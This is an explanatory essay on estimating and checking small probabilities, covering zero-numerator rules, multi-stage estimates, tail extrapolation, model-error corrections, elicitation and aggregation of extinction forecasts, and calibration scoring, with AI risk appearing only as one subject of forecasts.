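*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of contrast agents, which radiologists give to patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. Its risk is probably low, but these results can't show that it is zero.

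The rule of three gives an upper limit. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all 167 avoid a reaction is (1 − p)^167. To find the risk at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance, set

(1 − p)^167 = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 167 × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/167, or 1.8 percent. In general, if an event hasn't happened in n trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications in more than 30 patients. With only 10 patients, the rule gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

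The bound is a poor best guess of the risk because it is deliberately set near the highest risk consistent with the data. The absence of reactions in 167 patients is also weak evidence that the new agent is safer than the old one, because there would be a 78 percent chance of seeing none even if the two were equally risky.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead. It assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. This is like drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for p, then another for each patient, who has a reaction if their number is below p. The 167 patients' numbers and p make 168 points, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into 169 gaps. The next patient's number is equally likely to fall in any of these gaps. Nobody has had a reaction, so all the patients' numbers are above p and only one gap is below it. The next patient's risk is therefore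 1/169, or 0.59 percent. If s of n patients had reacted, there would be s + 1 gaps below p out of n + 2, so the general formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Nobody thinks a new contrast agent is as likely to harm 90 percent of patients as 0.1 percent. Winkler and colleagues therefore imagine a doctor who expects a risk of 0.15 percent, the same as for the old agent, and is 95 percent sure that it is below 0.75 percent. They fit a probability distribution to those two beliefs, which is equivalent to having already seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 new patients, none of whom had a reaction, gives an estimated risk of 0.042/195, or 0.022 percent.

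Quigley, Revie and Dawson give another formula, 2/(5n), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. It approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error.

| Method | Calculation | Risk for the next patient |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three (upper bound) | 3/167 | 1.8%, or 1 in 56 |
| Laplace's rule | 1/169 | 0.59%, or 1 in 169 |
| Quigley and colleagues | 2/(5 × 167) | 0.24%, or 1 in 418 |
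| Winkler and colleagues' doctor | 0.042/195 | 0.022%, or about 1 in 4,600 |

All four figures come from the same patients, yet the highest is about 80 times the lowest. With so little data, the starting assumptions largely determine the answer. The doctor's estimate fell to a seventh of its original value because the fitted distribution puts about 80 percent of its weight on risks below 1 in 10,000. If the doctor had been as sure of the 0.15 percent as data from 5,000 earlier patients would justify, the estimate would barely have changed.

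These formulas are easy to overinterpret. Quigley and colleagues describe a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. Their formula estimates the new risk at 0.8 percent, compared with 1 percent before, and they take this to suggest an improvement. But if the risk had stayed at 1 percent, the hospital would still have had a 61 percent chance of seeing no preventable deaths among those patients.

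An upper bound can also mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a metabolic disorder that affects about 1 in 250,000 babies, after the same test had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Her chance of having the disorder depended on how often the test gives false alarms. The rule of three's upper bound on the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of being ill, while the best estimate of that rate gave 5.3 percent. Overstating the false-alarm rate made the illness look about a third as likely, so the upper bound was not the cautious choice.

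### Breaking an event into steps

For an event with no useful record, a forecaster can list what would have to happen first and multiply the probabilities. The chance that A, B and C all happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Engineers use this method for nuclear reactors. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first to apply it on a large scale to a complex engineered system. The method works best when engineers know how the parts can fail and how often they do.

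Small errors in the probability of each step build up when an estimate multiplies many steps together. If each of six steps has a 60 percent chance, the chance that all six happen is 4.7 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is 26 percent. It is hard to tell 60 percent from 80 percent for something nobody has observed, but the difference changes this answer by a factor of more than five.

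In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He reached this figure by dividing the contest into six stages and giving Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each, as quoted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). Trump won, and *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver as later writing that 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate.

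The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast as an example of what he calls the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* quotes his objections. Yudkowsky argues that people tend to give each stage a middling probability, so adding stages can push almost any total toward zero. He says they also forget that an event can happen without passing through every listed stage, and fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time a late stage arrived.

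Yudkowsky thinks the failure to update was the main problem with the Trump forecast. Anyone who had watched Trump survive four stages would have realized they had underestimated his support. If his chances of passing each stage had started at 50 percent and risen to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 90, his chance of passing all six would have been 14 percent, within the range Silver later preferred.

Yudkowsky criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that someone frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that the only other route he found plausible had less than a 0.1 percent chance. He agreed that it is hard to imagine an unlikely step as though it had really happened, but pointed out that businesses successfully predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who get past each stage. Sales are easier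 to predict this way because a business can measure those shares and correct its estimates, which nobody can do for revival.

Multiplying conditional probabilities can produce a wide range of estimates. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split the risk that AI systems permanently disempower humanity by 2070 into six conditional steps, with probabilities from 40 to 95 percent, and multiplied them to get about 5 percent. When he used low or high estimates instead, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. He noted that the product was a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without every step. A three-step version also gave about 5 percent, but it wasn't an independent check because he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent. By May 2022, his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent.

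The opposite mistake is to list too many routes. Suppose a homeowner thinks of eight ways for water to get into the basement, such as a burst pipe, a blocked drain and a failed pump, and gives each a 2 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15 percent, which is three times the base rate for the thousand houses. People can give a scenario at least 1 or 2 percent because it is easy to picture, even when the right figure is 0.1 percent. The routes may also overlap, because a storm that blocks the drain may also stop the pump.

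The homeowner can avoid this by estimating the total chance first and then dividing it among the routes, leaving a share for causes that aren't on the list. If the separate estimates add up to more than the total, at least one of them is wrong. When an estimate comes from multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps, it helps to redo it with fewer steps without looking at the first answer.

Listing the routes in advance isn't always possible. Jackson and colleagues argue that the methods used for reactors need significant changes to suit AI systems, which can fail in ways nobody has listed.

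### Extrapolating from smaller events

Some disasters are large versions of common events. Suppose an insurer has recorded 1,000 losses above 10,000 dollars in ten years, and 100 of them were above 100,000. Losses ten times as large were one-tenth as common. If this pattern holds for larger losses, the insurer should expect ten losses above 1 million dollars in ten years and one above 10 million. The chance of a loss above 100 million would be about 1 percent a year, even though the insurer has never seen one.

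This pattern is called a power law. The number of events larger than x is proportional to x^−α, where α is 1 for this insurer. If α were larger, losses would become rare more quickly as their size increased. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line, so extrapolating means extending the line beyond the data.

Different curves can fit small events about equally well but give very different probabilities for large ones. In an analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, David Roodman compares two patterns for storms with a strength above 100. In both, half the storms are stronger than 200. Under a power law, the share of storms above a given strength halves each time that strength doubles, so 12.5 percent are stronger than 800. Under an exponential pattern, the share halves with every additional 100 points, so only 0.8 percent are stronger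 than 800.

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012), by Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard, applies the method to terrorism. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. From the sizes of terrorist attacks worldwide, Clauset and Woodard estimated that there had been an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack that deadly since 1968, which would make the September 11 attacks unusual but not extremely improbable.

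In their *Rejoinder* (2014), Clauset and Woodard argue that the smooth pattern in the sizes of attacks may allow accurate estimates of large ones. They also call the pattern a puzzle, because individual attacks depend so much on local circumstances. Since nobody can explain the pattern, it might stop just beyond the largest attack on record.

There are often practical reasons to distrust the tail, the part of the curve that describes the largest events. If everything the insurer covers is worth 50 million dollars, a loss of 100 million is impossible, even if the line gives it a probability above zero. Large losses can also have different causes from small ones, and years of claims for burst pipes and kitchen fires don't help estimate the chance of an earthquake. The tail is also suspect if the largest recorded events fall above or below the line, although with only a few of them it is hard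 to tell whether the curve really bends there or the gap is due to chance.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Suppose a careful model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. That is the chance of disaster if the model is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster, A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, and the vertical bar means "given". If the model has a 1 percent chance of being wrong and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the calculation is

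0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

The total is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the model more precise would hardly change the total. The correction barely matters for a larger risk; Ord and colleagues note that it might change 10 percent to 10.001 percent.

Estimating a 1 percent chance of a serious mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study that estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every serious flaw leads to a retraction. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it.

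Mistakes can occur in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory, and checking the arithmetic can catch only the first kind. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats its interior.

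Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. An analysis used in the collider's safety report put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk.

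The argument did have a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however many others have been destroyed. After allowing for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, lower than the original bound. Correcting the argument therefore revealed no greater danger, but the gap showed that a group of experts could miss a flaw in an important safety argument.

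Physicists took a more robust approach to the main fear about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which was that it might create a black hole. They made three arguments, all of which would have to fail for the danger to be real. The first was that any such black hole would evaporate. The second was that if it didn't, it should still be electrically charged, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth if they were dangerous. The third was that a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or be of a kind that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

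The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. If there were a one in a million chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the probability of disaster would be 10^−12, which is 10^28 times as large as 10^−40.

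The hardest term to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is for the collider. Anyone can therefore make a risk look alarming by choosing a high value. A flaw in a safety argument removes one reason for thinking that disaster is unlikely, but it doesn't make disaster likely, and the forecaster has to rely on whatever other evidence there is. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. The argument that it is safe could be wrong, but there is no more reason to think that dropping the pencil would end the world than that holding on to it would.

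A second, independent model reduces this problem a lot. Suppose two models each put the risk at one in a million, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when every model used is wrong, the total risk falls from about 11 in a million with one model to about 1.1 in a million with two. But models that use the same data or theory can be wrong together, so the second may add much less. Asking several people for estimates, the subject of the next section, has the same limitation.

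### One storm estimated three ways

The Carrington event of September 1859, one of the strongest geomagnetic storms on record, produced auroras as far south as Havana. A forecaster might want to estimate the chance of another storm at least that strong in the next ten years. Scientists measure a storm by how far it weakens the Earth's magnetic field, in nanotesla. A common estimate for the 1859 storm is 850 nanotesla, although *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) gives 1,760. *A Pileup of Coronal Mass Ejections Produced the Largest Geomagnetic Storm* (2024) gives 412 for the storm of May 2024, the strongest in two decades.

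The first step is to count how often the event has happened. *The Extreme Space Weather Event of 1872 February* (2025) concludes that the geomagnetic storms of 1872 and 1921 were comparable to the one in 1859. Three storms in 167 years imply a 16 percent chance of at least one per decade. But this record starts in 1859 because there was a huge storm that year, so including that storm biases the estimate upward. Leaving it out gives 11 percent.

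The modern index of storm strength began in 1957, and no storm since then has reached 850. Laplace's rule, applied to those 69 years, gives a probability of 1/71 per year, or about 13 percent per decade. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 36 percent per decade.

Extrapolation gives a much wider spread. In *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, Riley and Love (2017) estimated 10.3 percent per decade with a power law (95 percent interval 0.9 to 18.7) and 3.0 percent with a lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail (95 percent interval 0.6 to 9.0). Roodman got 17.6 percent from a power law but found that the strongest modern storms fell below the fitted line. A more flexible curve gave him 0.33 percent. In *Updating My Risk Estimate for the Geomagnetic "Big One"*, he raised this to 0.70 percent, with an interval from 0 to 11.6, because the standard formulas he had used are unreliable with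 few large events.

The older storms are evidence against the thinnest-tailed curves. *Extreme Solar Eruptions and their Space Weather Consequences* (2017) uses a thin-tailed curve to estimate that a "1,000-year" storm would measure 845 nanotesla, and argues that power laws overestimate. But *Extreme solar events* (2022) cites evidence that three storms have exceeded that size in about 160 years. If such storms came once in 1,000 years on average, the chance of three or more in 160 years would be about 1 in 1,600. However, the old measurements are rough, and the figure for 1872 comes from a single station.

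The forecaster can also break the storm into steps. A powerful enough eruption has to occur, it has to hit the Earth, and its magnetic field has to point south. An eruption in July 2012 might have caused a storm as strong as the Carrington event if it had not missed the Earth, as *The Gannon Storm* (2026) notes. Another fast eruption reached the Earth with its magnetic field pointing north and caused no large storm. Suppose the Sun produces one such eruption every 20 years, one in six hits the Earth, and half of those have a southward field. The chance per decade is roughly 0.5 × 1/6 × 1/2, or 4 percent. These inputs are guesses, and doubling the eruption rate would almost double the answer.

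The model-error formula is a better way to combine these figures than averaging, which would make little sense because several use the same data. A forecaster who is 80 percent sure of Roodman's 0.70 percent, and would otherwise accept the roughly 12 percent from the counts, gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 12, or about 3 percent. Another who rejects the thin-tailed curve and counts all three old storms gets 16 percent. A reasonable range is therefore 3 to 16 percent per decade, or about 0.3 to 1.7 percent per year.

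A forecaster who needs a single number and gives the thin-tailed curve a one-in-three chance of being right would estimate about an 8 percent chance of such a storm per decade. The chance of a blackout lasting months is lower, because power grids would also have to fail, and Roodman considers it an open question how much damage the storm would do.

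## Asking people for small probabilities and combining their answers

Researchers who want a probability for human extinction usually ask people for estimates because, unlike with solar storms, there are no past cases to count. When the probability is small, the procedure for asking, called elicitation, and the rule for combining the answers can each change the result by a factor of ten or more.

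### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Both problems appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, and 80 superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments had been unusually accurate. Those earlier forecasts were on questions that settled within about two years, such as who would win a foreign election. This tournament also asked about human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

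Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, describes its four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, and together wrote more than 5 million words.

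The organizers could pay bonuses for accuracy on short-term questions, but not on questions about 2100. They scored the questions about 2100 with reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the answers of the other experts and superforecasters and get better scores for closer predictions.

Karger had hoped that discussion would bring superforecasters and experts closer together, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts.

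### The public's two answers

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, their median answer was a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, between the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger's first thought was that the organizers could have just asked random people on the internet.

The institute then showed the same group ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction by 2100. The median fell from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

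When people answered the second time, they gave "odds", meaning 1-in-X figures, instead of percentages, and they also saw a list of rare events. Readers often describe the result as the effect of asking for odds, but some people may have taken the list as a hint that their first answer was too high. To separate these effects, the institute would need at least four groups who each answered once, in percentages or as 1 in X, with or without the examples.

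In a later survey, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. The examples therefore matter, but the format may matter too. Karger isn't sure whether these respondents are badly calibrated or are only trying to say that the risk is very low.

The lower figure isn't obviously the better one. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000. This is one of the few extinction risks with a physical record to draw on. The public's second answer makes extinction from all causes combined 600 times less likely than this estimate for natural causes alone. The survey shows that many respondents had no stable probability in mind, so neither median is a good measure of what they believed.

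### Whether the experts were anchored too

People tend to shift their estimates toward a number they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. Critics of the tournament suspect that anchoring influenced the experts as well. The briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5 percent, and the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3 percent. One participant suspected that others saw the briefing's 10 percent as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it.

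This evidence is indirect, because it shows only that the experts saw numbers that could have anchored them and that a different group's answers were easy to shift. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, because most experts had already formed views on these subjects and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but by September 2024 the institute had not tested it by trying the 1-in-X question on either group.

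The tournament's results give a little evidence about how much the list influenced people's answers. Superforecasters read the same briefing and gave a median of about 0.4 percent for AI, so the list didn't dictate everyone's answer. Both groups also gave estimates far below 1 percent for natural extinction, which shows that they can use very small numbers when they have something to base them on. However, the experts' settled views may have come from published estimates. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which people often cite such estimates, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

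The critic who raised the issue agrees that experts and superforecasters are probably harder to sway than the public, but points out that an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would still divide the experts' estimates by 750. Until someone runs the experiment, we won't know whether anchoring barely affects the expert medians or mostly determines them.

### Round numbers and the 1 percent floor

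People who answer in whole percentages can't give an answer between 0 and 1 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 must either call the event impossible or overstate its probability a hundredfold. Suppose 100 people all believe the chance is 1 in 10,000, and 80 write 0 while 20 write 1 percent. The mean is 0.2 percent, which is 20 times too high, and the median is 0. No way of combining these answers can recover the 1 in 10,000 that all 100 people believe.

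Allowing decimals helps only people who think of using them. According to Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about its research plans, people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero. But they give an unlikely event too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, so asking for a probability can raise the estimate.

Karger gives an example from a New York Times podcast, in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, she said that she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." She may have been using "15%" more like the word "unlikely" than as a numerical estimate.

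### Better ways to ask

Asking for "1 in N" removes the lower limit on people's answers, because each extra zero makes the chance ten times smaller. It is unclear whether people understand this format better than probabilities. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes earlier research that favored frequencies and a 2009 study of weather forecasts in which people did better with probabilities. Those studies tested how well people read a forecast, which may differ from how well they produce one.

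A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities as much room as large ones. *The Improbability Scale* proposes using minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability, so that certainty is 0, 1 percent is 2 and 1 in 10,000 is 4. Each step up the scale means the outcome is ten times less likely. Being struck by lightning in a given year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. However, people who have no idea how likely something is may choose the middle of the scale, which is 1 in 100,000 on a scale from 0 to 10.

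Known risks can give people a sense of what small probabilities mean. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that someone in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000.

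The comparison worked because Rodriguez knew something that connected the two risks. Knowing how often lightning kills people doesn't help anyone estimate the chance of human extinction, so the same number could merely anchor their answers to that question. Karger says he doesn't yet know whether examples improve answers on average. He thinks researchers can find out by asking about rare events whose frequency they already know. An early experiment with a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers. In the meantime, a list of examples should cover the whole range from common to extremely rare, so it doesn't push everyone's answers in one direction.

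A reader of Morris's post suggested having respondents first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. The reader also suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who gives 1 percent to extinction from any disease and 0.8 percent to extinction from natural pandemics would be told that these answers attribute 80 percent of the risk to natural pandemics, and could then change either number.

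The easiest check is to ask the same person the same question twice, in different forms. Suppose a neighbor says there is a 5 percent chance that a typical basement in the district will flood this year, and a week later says 1 in 500, which is 25 times lower. The interviewer can point out that among 1,000 houses, the first answer means 50 flooded basements and the second means two, and ask which is closer to what the neighbor expects. If the neighbor can't choose, the interviewer should record the answer as "between 0.2 and 5 percent".

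### Three ways to combine the same forecasts

Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 8.2 percent. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 0.86 percent. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

| Rule | Original five | If the lowest were 1 in a trillion | If the highest were 60% |
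|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean | 8.2% | 8.2% | 14.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.86% | 0.02% | 1.1% |

The mean is the right answer if exactly one of the five people is correct and each is equally likely to be that person. The calculation is then the same as the earlier formula for model error, with five models instead of two. The highest forecasts mostly determine the mean. The two people who said 10 and 30 percent contribute 40 of the 41.1 percentage points that the five forecasts add up to, and if the other three had all said zero, the mean would still be 8 percent.

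The median uses only the order of the forecasts, which protects it from typing errors and exaggeration but also discards real information. It would still be 1 percent if the two most worried people had said 2 and 3 percent instead of 10 and 30.

The geometric mean of odds treats disagreements as ratios, so moving from 1 percent to 0.1 percent counts about as much as moving from 10 percent to 1 percent. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery triples everyone's odds, the combined odds triple too, which is not generally true of the mean. The method works worst for very small probabilities, which people have the most trouble telling apart. One person who writes "1 in a trillion" when they only mean "very unlikely" cuts the result by a factor of 40, and a single zero makes it zero. A few superforecasters in the tournament answered zero, so anyone using this rule has to decide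 whether to drop or replace those answers.

A planner has a good reason to use the mean if one of the five forecasters may understand the disaster much better than the others, but the planner can't tell which. If the extreme answers look careless, the median is safer. The planner should choose the rule before seeing the combined estimate, and publish the individual forecasts so that others can combine them differently.

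Some forecasters also adjust the combined figure. Peker and Wilkening (2024), in *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, note that combined probabilities are often too cautious and that pushing them away from 50 percent can improve calibration, though it can also cause problems. Forecasters do this because several people with separate evidence against an event should together be surer than any one of them. But 50 percent is a strange reference point for most rare events, and an adjustment that is mild near 50 percent can be drastic for a rare event. For example, squaring the odds moves 55 percent to about 60 percent, but 1 percent to about 0.01 percent.

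### Why more experts may not help

A larger panel may not average out its members' errors. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined decades of expert forecasts that gave a single best guess, and found that their errors appear to have very fat tails, so enormous misses are common enough to keep disrupting the average, however many guesses go into it. Adding experts made the results worse, and so did making the panel more diverse.

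One extreme answer can distort an average more when people answer in the form "1 in N" than when they give probabilities, because N has no upper limit and a probability can't exceed 1. The five forecasts above correspond to 1 in 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 3.3. The average of those Ns is about 2,200, which would make the combined chance 0.045 percent, more than 180 times lower than the mean of the probabilities. If the lowest forecast were 1 in a trillion, the average N would be about 200 billion. Anyone combining answers in this format should first convert them to probabilities or odds.

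Cooke recommends asking each expert for a probability distribution and combining those instead. For the basements, each expert could give low, middle and high figures for how many of the 1,000 houses will flood, with a 5 percent chance that the true number is below the low figure and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. With answers like these, Cooke found that larger and more diverse panels do help.

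Cooke found that giving more weight to experts whose measured performance is better improves the results further. Performance at forecasting extinction can't be measured, and outcomes are known for only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all of them short-term. The organizers instead measured how well participants predicted each other's forecasts. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, shows how much difference weighting by this skill would make. Superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, and those in the bottom fifth put it at 7 percent. For experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 percent.

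Clancy suggests that people who predict others' forecasts well plausibly understand opposing arguments best, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But the pattern could also arise without any difference in understanding, if people assume that others think much as they do. Anyone with an unusual view would then predict badly, and when most answers are near zero, the answers furthest from the rest in percentage points are the high ones. Karger and colleagues did find that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Giving more weight to people who predict others' forecasts well could therefore lower the combined estimate even if the worried participants were right.

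## Checking whether small probabilities are calibrated

The best reason to trust one forecaster's small probabilities over another's would be a record showing that the unlikely events happened about as often as the forecaster said they would. Such a record is simple to keep, but for rare events it must include far more forecasts than most people ever make to be informative.

### Building a calibration table

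Suppose Cora writes down each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, along with the exact event, the deadline and the source that will settle it. Later she sorts her forecasts into groups, or bins, with similar probabilities. She adds up the probabilities in each bin to get the number of events she expected, then compares that with the number that happened.

The table shows what she would learn from 100 forecasts at each of four probability levels if exactly the expected number of events occurred. The third column gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate.

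| Cora's forecast | Events in 100 | True rates that fit | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 40–60% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 13–29% | 2.3 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.6–11% | 7 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.03–5.4% | over 200 |

The true chance of the events she called 1 percent could be five times as high, or one-fortieth as high, even though every row looks perfect. The lowest bin is the least informative because so few events fall in it.

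Wide bins make errors in the smallest forecasts even harder to detect. Suppose a bin for "0 to 10 percent" holds 100 forecasts of 9 percent and 100 of 0.1 percent, so Cora expects 9.1 events. If the second hundred should all have been 1 percent, she would expect 10 instead, and nobody could notice the difference. Splitting the low end by ratios is better, for example into 3 to 10 percent, 1 to 3 percent and 0.3 to 1 percent, even though some bins will then be nearly empty.

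By the rule of three, a forecaster needs about 300 comparable forecasts with no event to rule out a true rate of 1 percent, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1 percent. At one forecast a week, the first would take almost 6 years and the second about 58. If the event occurs once, ruling out 0.1 percent takes about 4,700 forecasts.

The smaller test can still catch a tenfold underestimate by someone who says 0.1 percent. The chance of seeing no events in 300 forecasts is 74 percent if the true rate is 0.1 percent, but only 5 percent if it is 1 percent.

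These numbers apply only if the events are independent. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone forecasting 2025 American politics in September 2024, when many of the answers depended on who would win the presidential election. Three hundred such forecasts may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence.

### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule scores each forecast separately, so it doesn't need bins. The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, or log score, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. Lower is better for both, and both are proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

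Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance, and one forecaster says 1 percent while another says 0.1 percent.

| | Says 1% | Says 0.1% | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.980 | 0.998 | |
| Expected Brier score | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.00008 |
| Log score if it doesn't happen | 0.010 | 0.001 | |
| Log score if it happens | 4.61 | 6.91 | |
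| Expected log score | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.014 |

If a forecaster says 0.1 percent when the true probability is 1 percent, the expected score is 1 percent of the score if the event happens plus 99 percent of the score if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for an error is the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, here 0.009². That is slightly less than the 0.01² penalty for saying 51 percent when the truth is 50. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the tenfold error is about 70 times as large as for the one-point error.

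The Brier score's insensitivity to small probabilities can change which forecaster ranks first. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50 percent base rate and 50 with a 5 percent base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50 percent questions averages 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but cuts the average score on the 50 percent questions from 0.25 to 0.15. This second forecaster averages about 0.1, which is lower and therefore better.

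The log score has the opposite problem, because it gives an infinite penalty to a wrong zero, a forecast of zero for something that then happens. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points with pride to their 100 percent forecast that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, when the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates. If it hadn't, the market's log score would have been about 2.5 and the superforecasters' would have been infinite, however good the rest of their record was. Anyone using the log score therefore has to replace zeros with some minimum, which determines the penalty for a wrong zero. With a minimum of 0.01 percent, the penalty is 9.2.

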